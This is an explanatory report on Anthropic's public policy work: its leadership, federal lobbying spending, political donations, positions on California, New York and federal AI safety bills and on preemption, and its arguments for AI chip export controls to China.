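# Anthropic's policy team: lobbying, legislative positions and export-control advocacy

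## What is Anthropic's policy team, and how does it try to influence governments?

Anthropic is a San Francisco-based AI company that makes a family of models called Claude. It is a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter), and it holds that the technology it sells is dangerous enough to need regulation.

The company's public policy team takes that view to governments. Four terms come up in many of its proposals. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models; laws usually identify such companies by the computing power they use, their training costs or their revenue. A safety framework is a developer's written plan for testing its models for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and for limiting those risks. Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. This matters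 in AI because several states have passed laws, but Congress has not yet agreed on a general one. Export controls are US rules that ban or require a licence for selling certain goods to certain countries. Here the goods are mostly AI chips and the tools for making them.

### Who runs the team

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, led public policy for more than five years. In March 2026 he became head of public benefit and took charge of the new Anthropic Institute, which brings together three research teams: one stress-tests models, another studies how people use them, and the third tracks their effect on jobs and the economy. Sarah Heck, who had been the company's head of external affairs, took over the policy team. She had earlier worked at the payments company Stripe and on the White House National Security Council. Anthropic's announcement listed the team's priorities as model safety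 and transparency, protection for electricity customers, infrastructure investment, export controls and "democratic leadership in AI". The company also said it would open its first Washington office that spring.

The team's size is unclear. The Verge, citing Anthropic, reported that it tripled in 2025. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence*, based on plans the company shared, puts the tripling in 2026. In its own announcement, Anthropic said only that the team is growing. Both reports could be right, which would mean a ninefold increase in two years, but it seems more likely that they describe the same tripling and somebody got the year wrong.

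Heck reported to Daniela Amodei, the company's president, when she took the job. On 4 August 2026, Anthropic named its first chief global affairs officer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who had just left the presidency of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Anthropic put him in charge of policy, international engagement and relations with governments worldwide. He also reports to Amodei, a spokesperson told Dastin (2026) in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*. Since he oversees policy, Heck presumably now works under him, though the announcement does not mention her.

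Cuéllar had sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent four-person body responsible for holding the company to its public mission, since January. He gave up that seat to take the new post. He had also co-led a 2025 study that informed SB 53, a California transparency law that Anthropic endorsed and that regulates the company he now represents.

### Lobbyists, in-house and hired

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires a company that employs lobbyists to register with Congress and report every quarter what it spent, which bills and subjects it raised, and which parts of the government it approached. Anthropic began lobbying in 2023 through outside firms, which it paid about $210,000 that year, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Its own *Lobbying Registration* took effect on 19 March 2024.

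For the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic named seven in-house lobbyists and reported contacts with both houses of Congress and the White House. The lobbyists raised export controls, permits for energy infrastructure, AI in health care, a children's online safety bill and the annual defence bill, among many other topics. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) highlighted other topics that came directly from a dispute with the Pentagon: military procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy".

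That quarrel was over Anthropic's limits on how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon had signed an agreement with the company in July 2025 worth up to $200 million. In March 2026, after the dispute, it designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic launching 'presidential engagement' effort ahead of 2028 election*). Anthropic has challenged the designation in court, Dastin reported in August.

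In the second quarter the lobbyists also met officials at the Commerce and Treasury departments, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). They had a pressing reason to meet Commerce, which in June had imposed export controls on Anthropic that temporarily stopped it from selling its top models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreigners. Anthropic, which had long argued for export controls on chips, had to negotiate an end to the controls on its models.

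Anthropic also hires outside lobbying firms with ties to each party, which add contacts its own staff may lack. The Washington Examiner reports that Anthropic has paid nearly $1 million since 2023 to two firms founded by Republican lobbyists, Acquia Group and Continental Strategy. On the Democratic side, Tower 19 had received about $250,000, and Avenue Solutions, which advertises "well-established relationships with Democratic Members and their staff", signed on at the start of 2026.

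The party loyalties of Anthropic's staff have caused more trouble. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused the company of keeping liberal staffers to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda" and of seeking rules that would favour its own business. Heck in effect replied in March 2026, when she told Axios that "we're growing a bipartisan team in Washington".

The lobbyists' employment histories partly support both of them. Legilist, a site that compiles lobbying filings, lists eight people who have lobbied for Anthropic in-house. Four had worked for Democratic members of Congress, three had worked for a Republican member or in a Republican administration, and only a committee job is listed for the eighth. Three of the eight also served in the Biden administration: Rachel Appleton at the Justice Department, Justin Maturo at the Defense Department and Benjamin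 Merkel as a White House liaison to the Senate. Maturo and Merkel first appeared in Anthropic's filings in early 2026, well after the row with Sacks began, so the company evidently did not respond by avoiding such hires. But Sacks offered little evidence beyond where people used to work, which is weak evidence of whose agenda they lobby for now.

The board also has ties to both parties. In February 2026 Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026). Another director, Netflix founder Reed Hastings, and his wife have given Democrats more than $20 million in recent years.

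### What the lobbying costs

Anthropic's quarterly filings, which Legilist collects, give the following totals for federal lobbying.

| Year | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $100,000 | $150,000 | $220,000 | $250,000 |
| 2025 | $360,000 | $920,000 | $1,010,000 | $840,000 |
| 2026 | $1,560,000 | $1,970,000 | | |

The figure for April to June 2026 comes from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). None of these figures include work on state bills, because the disclosure law covers only federal lobbying.

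Anthropic, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the previous quarter, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). This total is not directly comparable with the companies' own filings, which add up to $4.42 million for the second quarter, while POGO's figures imply about $6.1 million. POGO probably added the fees that outside firms report separately.

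The same difference in counting may explain why the Washington Examiner has Anthropic spending $1.1 million in the last quarter of 2025, when the company's own filing has $840,000. (The newspaper also calls these sums "monthly". They are quarterly, and a reader who took the word at face value would overstate the spending threefold.)

Its headline links the growth to the clash with the Trump administration, but the dates only partly fit. Spending more than doubled in the spring of 2025, while Congress was debating a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Anthropic opposed. Spending fell in the last quarter of 2025, even though the public row with Sacks broke out that October. The next big increase, of 86%, came in early 2026 at the same time as the Pentagon dispute, which fits the headline's explanation better.

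OpenAI is the closest comparison. It spent $560,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025, compared with Anthropic's $360,000. A year later Anthropic had overtaken it, spending $1.56 million to OpenAI's $1 million, and in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $1.97 million to OpenAI's $1.2 million. Nvidia started late and grew even faster, from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.9 million in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Its spending has since levelled off, at $1.3 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Tech Oversight's *$653 Million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists*, and $1.25 million in the second. Anthropic had therefore been outspending Nvidia for at least a quarter when *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reported it in July.

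All three spend far less than the biggest lobbying spenders. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) puts Meta's spending in the third quarter of 2025 at $5.8 million, nearly six times Anthropic's total. By the second quarter of 2026, Meta was spending about three times as much as Anthropic. Issue One counted 86 lobbyists working for Meta that quarter and 111 for Alphabet, Google's parent. But those companies also lobby on privacy, online safety and digital taxes, so their totals overstate what they spend lobbying on AI.

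### Hearings and written comments

The team does some of its persuading in public. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in July 2023, and Clark testified before the House select committee on China in June 2025. Hearings put the company's claims on the record and let lawmakers question them, whereas lobbying meetings leave little public record beyond a brief entry in a quarterly report.

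Anthropic also submits written comments to federal agencies, particularly on chip policy. When an agency proposes a rule or asks for advice, anyone may send in arguments, and officials read them before they settle the text. Anthropic's lobbyists have also reported working on the Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 rule that sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI chips.

### Money for elections

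Anthropic has spent far more on political donations than on lobbying. On 12 February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, more than five times what it had spent on federal lobbying in 2024 and 2025 combined. It gave another $20 million in late July. Dario Amodei has also personally made a $1 million political donation.

Republican and Democratic strategists jointly founded Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which may do some campaign work as long as campaigning is not its main purpose. According to Anthropic (2026), the group wants transparency rules for frontier developers, a federal framework that would not preempt state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards, export controls on AI chips, and narrow regulation aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. These positions are nearly the same as Anthropic's own. The company maintained that they do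 not serve its interests, since they would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself.

Leading the Future is a super PAC on the other side. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), Leading the Future has billionaire backers and links to OpenAI, and it planned to spend $125 million in 2026 on electing supporters of lighter regulation. Anthropic is giving $40 million to the opposite side, less than a third of that amount. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the imbalance when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

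Anthropic's side lost an early contest when Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who had sponsored his state's AI safety law, was defeated in a Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan by another assemblyman, Micah Lasher. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Public First Action gave $3 million to a PAC backing Bores, as part of a $10 million effort by groups with ties to Anthropic. Leading the Future campaigned against him. One primary is weak evidence of how voters see AI regulation. By mid-September Public First Action had still spent little of its money, though about $100,000 had gone on an advertisement praising Nikki Budzinski, a Democratic congresswoman from Illinois who favours government oversight of AI.

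Federal law bars a company from giving its own money to candidates for Congress, but a corporate PAC can give directly to their campaigns. Anthropic has therefore also set up a conventional corporate PAC, AnthroPAC, which registered on 3 April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that employees fund it voluntarily, up to $5,000 each a year, and that it is to give to candidates of both parties. Its donations will be small compared with the gifts to Public First Action.

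### The 2028 candidates

In October 2026 Anthropic advertised for someone to build a "presidential engagement" programme for the 2028 election. The job is to work out who is likely to run in each party, offer the candidates and their advisers lessons in AI policy "on equal terms", and prepare Anthropic's executives to meet them. It also covers the party platforms, the conventions and the transition to a new administration. The in-house team that briefs candidates will also run the company's political funding.

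Companies have always dealt with presidential campaigns, usually through their government affairs staff. Bruce Freed, president of the Center for Political Accountability, told Forlini that he had not seen a company do this through such a formal programme, and he saw it as an effort "aimed at shaping or staving off government regulation or oversight". "Shaping" seems more accurate than "staving off", because Anthropic has just given $40 million to a group that wants more regulation. Katie Harbath, who runs the advisory firm Anchor Change, thought the company was starting early on its relationship with "whomever will be in the White House in 2029".

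## Which AI laws has Anthropic backed or opposed, and on what terms?

Anthropic's first big legislative fight was over SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It would have required anyone spending more than $100 million to train a model to write and follow a safety framework, which the bill called a "safety and security protocol". The framework had to include enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause a catastrophe, meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state could have sued for large penalties over inadequate precautions before anyone was harmed. Anthropic's main objection was to this provision, which it calls pre-harm enforcement.

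### SB 1047: "support if amended"

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic told the chair of the California Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as it stood. It promised its support if legislators made all of the changes it proposed, and said it "may or may not" support the bill if they made only some.

The biggest change was to remove most enforcement before harm occurred. The state could still act against a company that had no framework, or that ignored or lied about the one it had, and it could step in when a catastrophe was imminent. But it could not penalise a company just for having a poor framework. The bill would also have created an agency, the Frontier Model Division, to help define and enforce the standards. Anthropic wanted to drop the agency, which would have had little to do once most early enforcement was removed.

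Anthropic instead wanted developers to worry about liability. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the developer's framework when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. If a defect in the framework had contributed to the catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic granted that courts rightly don't blame a laptop maker when a terrorist uses its laptop to plan an attack, but a laptop maker can't realistically prevent that, whereas an AI developer can train its model to refuse.

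Anthropic argued that the state should not judge safety frameworks in advance because nobody yet knew what a good one looked like. It described the frameworks as "wet clay". Senior staff had spent months writing its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. An agency that had never built a frontier model could easily require the wrong things, and the whole industry would be stuck with them.

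It also thought that liability would appeal to honest sceptics, who could ignore risks they didn't believe in and accept the risk of being sued. I think this is the weakest part of the proposal. A company that thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely won't spend much to avoid being sued over one, even though its precautions most need improving. A big enough catastrophe could also cost more than the developer could pay.

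Many of the other requests were narrower. Anthropic asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident, because a short deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident. It wanted whistleblower protections to cover employees but not contractors, and to apply only to complaints related to the safety framework. It also wanted to delete a section on uniform pricing for compute and another requiring cloud providers to check the identity of large customers.

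### The August letter and the veto

The committee accepted many of these changes, including the removal of the Frontier Model Division. On 21 August Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's version. Anthropic believed that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", but "we are not certain of this". Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign it.

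Amodei still had several objections. The bill made audits mandatory and let a state agency set binding requirements for auditors, which he feared could bring back pre-harm enforcement indirectly. He also objected that the attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction before any harm had occurred, that the deadline for reporting incidents was still too short, and that the whistleblower terms were still open to abuse. He thought companies could cope with all of this if the state used its powers with restraint.

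The letter also makes two points that matter for what Anthropic did later. It warns that under laws requiring only transparency, companies could declare "very weak" safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It also predicts that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once the industry had better established practices.

Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

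### SB 53

Wiener's next attempt was SB 53, which drew on the work of an expert group that Newsom convened after the veto. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on their risk assessments before releasing powerful new models, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. A company that breaks the commitments in its own framework faces a fine.

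Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, without the hedging of the year before. It said the bill avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and would turn into law what Anthropic and several competitors were already doing. Compliance would therefore require little new work from Anthropic, which saw a benefit in preventing developers from quietly dropping these practices when competition got tougher. It also wanted improvements, such as more detail about developers' tests and a way for regulators to update the rules. Newsom signed the bill later that month.

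| | Original SB 1047 | Anthropic's July 2024 proposal | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | State can sue over inadequate precautions before any harm | Before harm, mostly limited to missing, ignored or misrepresented frameworks; liability after a catastrophe | Fines for breaking the disclosure rules or the developer's own commitments |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division, plus existing officials | No new agency | Existing state authorities |
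| Who is covered | Developers of models above $100 million in training cost and 10^26 operations | The same at first; the state could raise the threshold | Large developers of models above 10^26 operations |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |

Suppose a large developer's published framework promises only one afternoon of testing for whether its model could help someone make biological weapons. The developer does that testing, and nobody has been hurt. Under the original SB 1047, the state could sue because one afternoon of testing can't provide reasonable assurance. Under Anthropic's proposal, the state couldn't act against the developer at that point unless a catastrophe was imminent. But if somebody later used the model in an attack, the weak testing would count against the developer in court.

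Under SB 53 the developer also avoids a fine, because it did what it said it would do. The law has no equivalent of Anthropic's liability clause, so victims of a later attack would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

On this point, the law Anthropic endorsed is weaker than the one it had proposed, and is close to the transparency-only law Amodei had warned Newsom about. Anthropic did not list liability among the improvements it wanted, perhaps because it had concluded from the veto that a law with liability in it wouldn't pass.

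### The ten-year moratorium

While California was working on SB 53, Republicans in Congress were trying to stop states from passing such laws. The House version of President Trump's 2025 tax and spending bill included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. At the end of May, Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress to vote against the bill. The lobbying angered White House staff at a time when most tech companies were trying to win the administration's favor.

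Amodei argued against the ten-year ban in a *New York Times* essay on 5 June, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" because AI could change the world fundamentally within two years. In a passage quoted by Quartz, he added that without a federal plan, the ban would bring "the worst of both worlds", with states unable to act and no national policy to fall back on.

Supporters of the moratorium feared a patchwork of state rules. According to Albergotti, there were 600 AI bills in 2024, and about 100 became law. A company that offers one model nationwide may have to comply with every state's version, and the administration argued that this would confuse and slow the industry while China was catching up. The law scholar Kevin Frazier later made a similar case to a House subcommittee, warning that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could stall AI development and deprive Americans of its benefits.

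Anthropic agreed with much of this. "I am sympathetic to these concerns," Amodei wrote in the essay, according to *In 10 years, all bets are off*, and the company has repeatedly said that it prefers a single federal standard. But it objected that the moratorium would have removed state laws before a federal standard replaced them, if one ever did. Amodei wanted Congress and the White House to write a transparency standard. In the meantime, states could pass narrow disclosure rules that the federal standard could eventually override, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* summarised the idea.

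Anthropic then turned this into a proposal for federal legislation, broadly similar to SB 53. The largest developers would have to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a system card (a document describing the model's tests, their results and the safeguards). It would be illegal to lie about compliance or to punish employees who report violations. Anthropic wanted the standards to stay "flexible" and "lightweight".

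The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Anthropic had opposed it, but probably made little difference to the result. State attorneys general from both parties and some House Republicans also opposed it, and Albergotti had predicted that it would run into trouble with or without Anthropic's lobbying.

### New York's RAISE Act

Anthropic defended states' right to pass AI laws but did not support all of them. In June 2025 the New York legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblyman Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Jack Clark, who then ran Anthropic's policy work, neither endorsed nor flatly opposed it. He publicly complained that its definitions were vague, that the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents was too short, and that a company might get no chance to fix a problem before the state took action. He also said that multimillion-dollar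 fines for minor violations posed a real risk to smaller companies.

Bores called parts of this misleading. He replied that the bill applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on computing for final training runs, and that courts reserve maximum fines for severe violations. On the deadline, he said that financial firms already had 72 hours to report cyberattacks and that RAISE required only a short initial report.

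Bores was right about the smaller companies. A company that can spend $100 million on training runs isn't small, and Anthropic itself had told Newsom in 2024 that SB 1047, which had a similar threshold, would largely exempt smaller players. Anthropic was at least consistent on the deadline, since it had also asked California for 15 days.

New York enacted a revised version in December 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that it "harmonizes directly" with California's rules, although New York kept the 72-hour deadline. Anthropic now counts itself among the law's supporters, having said in June 2026 that it had supported the recent state transparency laws. WIRED credits it with helping to secure those in California and New York.

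The two laws are similar, which also weakens the complaint about a patchwork of state AI laws on frontier safety, but not on other subjects such as discrimination or child safety.

### Preemption comes back

The administration tried again in November 2025, when David Sacks and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led a push to put preemption of state AI laws into the annual defence bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Congress left it out. In December Trump signed an executive order that aimed for a "minimally burdensome national standard", quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considered unduly burdensome.

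Anthropic said much less about this round than about the moratorium. Shortly before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, it published a post that praised the law and called for a federal transparency standard, but did not mention the defence bill or the executive order. Its opposition became clearer in February, when it funded a group that opposes preemption without stronger federal safeguards.

Anthropic set out its own terms on 10 June in its Advanced AI Framework. It wrote that Congress should leave state laws alone unless Congress passes a federal law at least as strong as the framework's proposals on catastrophic risk. Even then, the federal law should displace state rules only on the matters it covers, such as testing for catastrophic risks. People could still sue under state law, and complying with the federal rules would not protect a developer from liability.

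These terms are much tougher than those of a year earlier. In June 2025, Amodei was willing to let a federal transparency law override state disclosure rules. Anthropic's later *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". The company wanted mandatory tests for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and the automation of AI research. It also wanted independent evaluators to publish their own views of those risks and the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

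Under this framework, an independent evaluator would examine the model and safeguards of the developer that spent one afternoon on testing. If the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, a government agency could act before anyone was hurt. It could seek a fine or stop the company from releasing more models until the company fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could restrict models already in use.

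This is pre-harm enforcement, which Anthropic had asked California to remove from SB 1047. This time Anthropic suggests more safeguards, for example that the agency might have to go to court for each remedy and should not be able to act on its own assessment of the risk. It also presents the blocking power as a range of options and would let policymakers start with a lighter one.

The timing of the change fits Amodei's 2024 forecast, but the reason for it doesn't really. He had expected stricter rules to make sense once best practices were better established. Two years later, Anthropic still described the evaluation of frontier AI as "young" and conceded that a mature system of independent evaluators "does not yet exist". The main change was that AI had become more dangerous. Anthropic pointed to its model Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities,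 including some in every major operating system and browser. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei now wanted regulators to treat AI like cars, aeroplanes or drugs, and to block or reverse the release of models that failed high safety standards.

Two preemption plans were under discussion in Washington at the time. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would block state AI laws for three years and require certain developers to address risks before releasing models, according to Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws*. Senator Marsha Blackburn was negotiating with the White House over a package combining preemption with child safety rules and deepfake protections.

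The advocacy group Demand Progress and its co-signatories called the ban on state regulation the heart of the Obernolte–Trahan draft and said "the rest is wrapping" (*Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Bullock, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged that its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance as written.

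Anthropic did not name either plan when it announced its framework, but it said the blocking power it wanted went beyond any existing proposal in Congress. By Anthropic's own test, then, neither plan was strong enough to justify overriding the states. Congress has not enacted either.

### Illinois and Massachusetts

With Congress stalled, Anthropic pursued its tougher demands in the states. It had already opposed Illinois's SB 3444 in April 2026. That bill, which OpenAI backed, would have shielded frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or caused over $1 billion in property damage, according to Fortune (2026). The bill's approach was nearly the opposite of Anthropic's 2024 proposal to California, which relied on liability to keep developers careful.

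Illinois instead enacted SB 315 in July. It resembles the California and New York laws, but it also requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, as Latham & Watkins explain in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI endorsed it. Anthropic's position is less clear, because its June announcement did not mention SB 315. The outside evaluator proposed in Anthropic's framework would go further than the Illinois auditor in one respect, by assessing how dangerous a company's models are as well as whether the company is complying.

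A proposal before the Massachusetts state senate would make developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic supports it, while OpenAI and Google oppose it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Two years earlier, mandatory audits had been one of Amodei's worries about SB 1047.

### The White House Accord

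On 29 September 2026 Amodei joined the heads of Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI at the White House to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI). The companies promised four layers of control over their frontier models: internal controls on dangerous capabilities, an internal team to check that those controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors to oversee the rest (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

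Some of the accord's measures overlap with what Anthropic had asked for in June, especially the outside auditor. But the accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, though, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

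## What has Anthropic asked of the White House, and why does it want chips kept from China?

Eighteen months before the accord, the White House asked the public for ideas for its planned AI Action Plan. Anthropic answered on 6 March 2025 with a ten-page letter to the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the president's science office. Anthropic expected "powerful AI" as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It used the term for systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone on a hard task for days or weeks. Those dates fall within Trump's term, so Anthropic wanted the government to start preparing at once.

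### The letter of March 2025

Anthropic wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model, American or foreign, for dangers to national security. Its example was R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had put online for anyone to download. When Anthropic tested it, R1 answered most questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious, though Anthropic didn't think the model was dangerous in itself.

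The letter tied the security of AI labs to export controls, because a spy who copied a frontier model would have what the chips the US had refused to sell could be used to make. Anthropic therefore asked for faster security clearances for people in the industry, new security standards for the computers that train models, and channels for labs and intelligence agencies to share warnings.

Anthropic also expected that training a single frontier model in 2027 would take about five gigawatts of power. It proposed that the United States build 50 gigawatts for AI by then, roughly the output of 50 large nuclear reactors. It wanted federal agencies to look for every case in which their employees process text, images, audio or video, and give them AI to help. To prepare for economic change, it proposed that the Census Bureau ask about AI in its surveys and that the White House and Congress study how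 AI might affect the tax base.

The Action Plan came out in July 2025.

| Anthropic's request | Action Plan |
|---|---|
| Government testing of models | Backed testing by the AI Safety Institute, now renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Tighter export controls | Endorsed denying advanced compute to adversaries |
| Lab security | Proposed a centre for sharing information on AI threats |
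| 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 | Faster permits for power and data centres, but no such target |
| Federal use of AI | Several matching measures on budgets and procurement |
| Preparation for economic change | Retraining for displaced workers and more study of AI's effect on jobs |

The overlap is large but weak evidence of Anthropic's influence. The science office had received more than 10,000 responses, and Anthropic's letter had praised Trump for making energy supply a priority from his first day.

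In its response to the plan, Anthropic called the support for safety research "excellent" but regretted that the plan included so little on transparency rules for frontier developers. It repeated that it opposed blocking state laws if Congress did not act. It also objected to the administration's decision, just before publishing the plan, to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China.

### Why chips

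Anthropic's case for chip controls starts from scaling laws, the finding that models become more capable as developers train them with more compute and data. Newer reasoning models also perform better when they use more compute on each question. A shortage of chips therefore limits the AI a country can develop and use.

In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, argued to a Senate subcommittee that chips are what China lacks. China has plenty of researchers, and in 2024 it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, over ten times what the US added. But it can't make advanced chips in large numbers, because export restrictions keep it from buying extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces. If the US also refuses to sell China finished chips, the US lead should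 grow.

Chhabra estimated that the best US-designed chips were around four times as capable as China's best. He added that US-designed chips are made in greater numbers, "likely by two orders of magnitude". The second estimate looks high. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, had told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and a hundred times that would be 20 million US-designed chips. Still, the gap in quantity is much larger than the gap in quality, and it matters more to the argument.

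In *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), its comments on the Diffusion Rule, Anthropic also estimated that by 2027, training could cost ten times as much in countries stuck with older chips as in countries with the newest American ones. It assumed that computing power doubles every two years, and at that rate a tenfold gap takes between six and seven years to open. The estimate therefore fits a country that in 2027 is still using chips from about 2020. Chinese companies could legally buy a much better chip than that, Nvidia's H800, until October 2023.

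The first step of the argument is the weakest, because compute limits a company at the frontier more than one following closely behind. The follower can copy through distillation, which means training its model on a stronger model's answers, and this takes far less compute than working everything out from scratch. Dario Amodei accepted this in a statement Anthropic published in July 2026. He wrote that distillation could bring China "within a few months" of the US, but that China could not overtake it without American chips. The company had promised more in its 2025 letter to the White House, where it presented tighter controls as a way to widen the lead.

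### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for sale to China under the existing controls, which limited processing speed. It has about 15% of the speed of the H100, the chip that many American labs were then using, so it is poorly suited to the initial training of a large model. Anthropic wanted it controlled anyway because it works well for generating text.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip must read the model's weights, the numbers set in training, from memory. The model's writing speed therefore depends heavily on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the memory and the processor. The H20 has slightly more bandwidth than the H100. Anthropic noted that Huawei had chips with more raw computing power than the H20, but that no Chinese-made chip matched the H20's bandwidth.

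Fast writing also helps with reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. Much of the compute goes into writing the attempts. As labs came to rely on this method, a chip that was bad at the older kind of training became much more useful.

In April 2025, about five weeks after Anthropic's letter, the administration began requiring a licence for H20 sales. The letter may not have prompted the decision, since Trump officials were already discussing such a step in January, according to Bloomberg, and members of Congress from both parties had asked for it. The administration reversed itself in July, and in August it agreed to grant licences in exchange for 15% of the revenue.

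### The Diffusion Rule and its loophole

Chips can also reach China through other countries. The Biden administration published the Diffusion Rule a week before it left office, partly to stop this. The rule put close allies in Tier 1, with few restrictions, and most other countries in Tier 2, with caps on how many advanced chips they could import. Adversaries, including China, were in Tier 3 and faced strict controls.

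Buyers in Tier 2 countries could order fewer than 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a licence and without counting towards their country's cap. Anthropic thought smugglers would exploit this. Elsewhere it had proposed that countries with a high risk of smuggling should sign an agreement with the US government before hosting any data centre with more than 50,000 American chips. Thirty orders of just under 1,700 chips would pass that threshold, with about 51,000 chips for around $1.2 billion, without an official reviewing any of them.

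The exemption limited how much each recipient could import per year, so a smuggler would need about 30 front companies. Anthropic pointed out that Chinese firms were rapidly setting up shell companies in third countries. It asked for a lower threshold but left the number to the government. A lower threshold would have had a limited effect, since even at 500 chips the same smuggler would need only about 100 companies. Anthropic also asked for more money for the Commerce Department bureau that enforces the controls, which looks at least as important.

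Although Anthropic wanted the rule to be stricter in some respects, it suggested letting Tier 2 countries with secure data centres buy more chips if their governments signed agreements against smuggling.

It also warned against delay, because Chinese firms were already stockpiling chips before the 15 May compliance deadline. On 13 May, two weeks after Anthropic made its requests, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, so Anthropic got almost nothing it had asked for. The department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries.

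### From the Gulf deals to the H200

That same week Trump toured the Gulf and announced AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Reuters reported that the UAE might import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The UAE promised to guard against diversion and to bring its security rules closer to America's, terms that resemble those Anthropic had proposed for such agreements. Amodei still objected to large training clusters in the region. In an internal memo that WIRED published that July, he argued that it was dangerous to hand authoritarian governments part of the AI supply chain. He also told staff in the memo that Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf.

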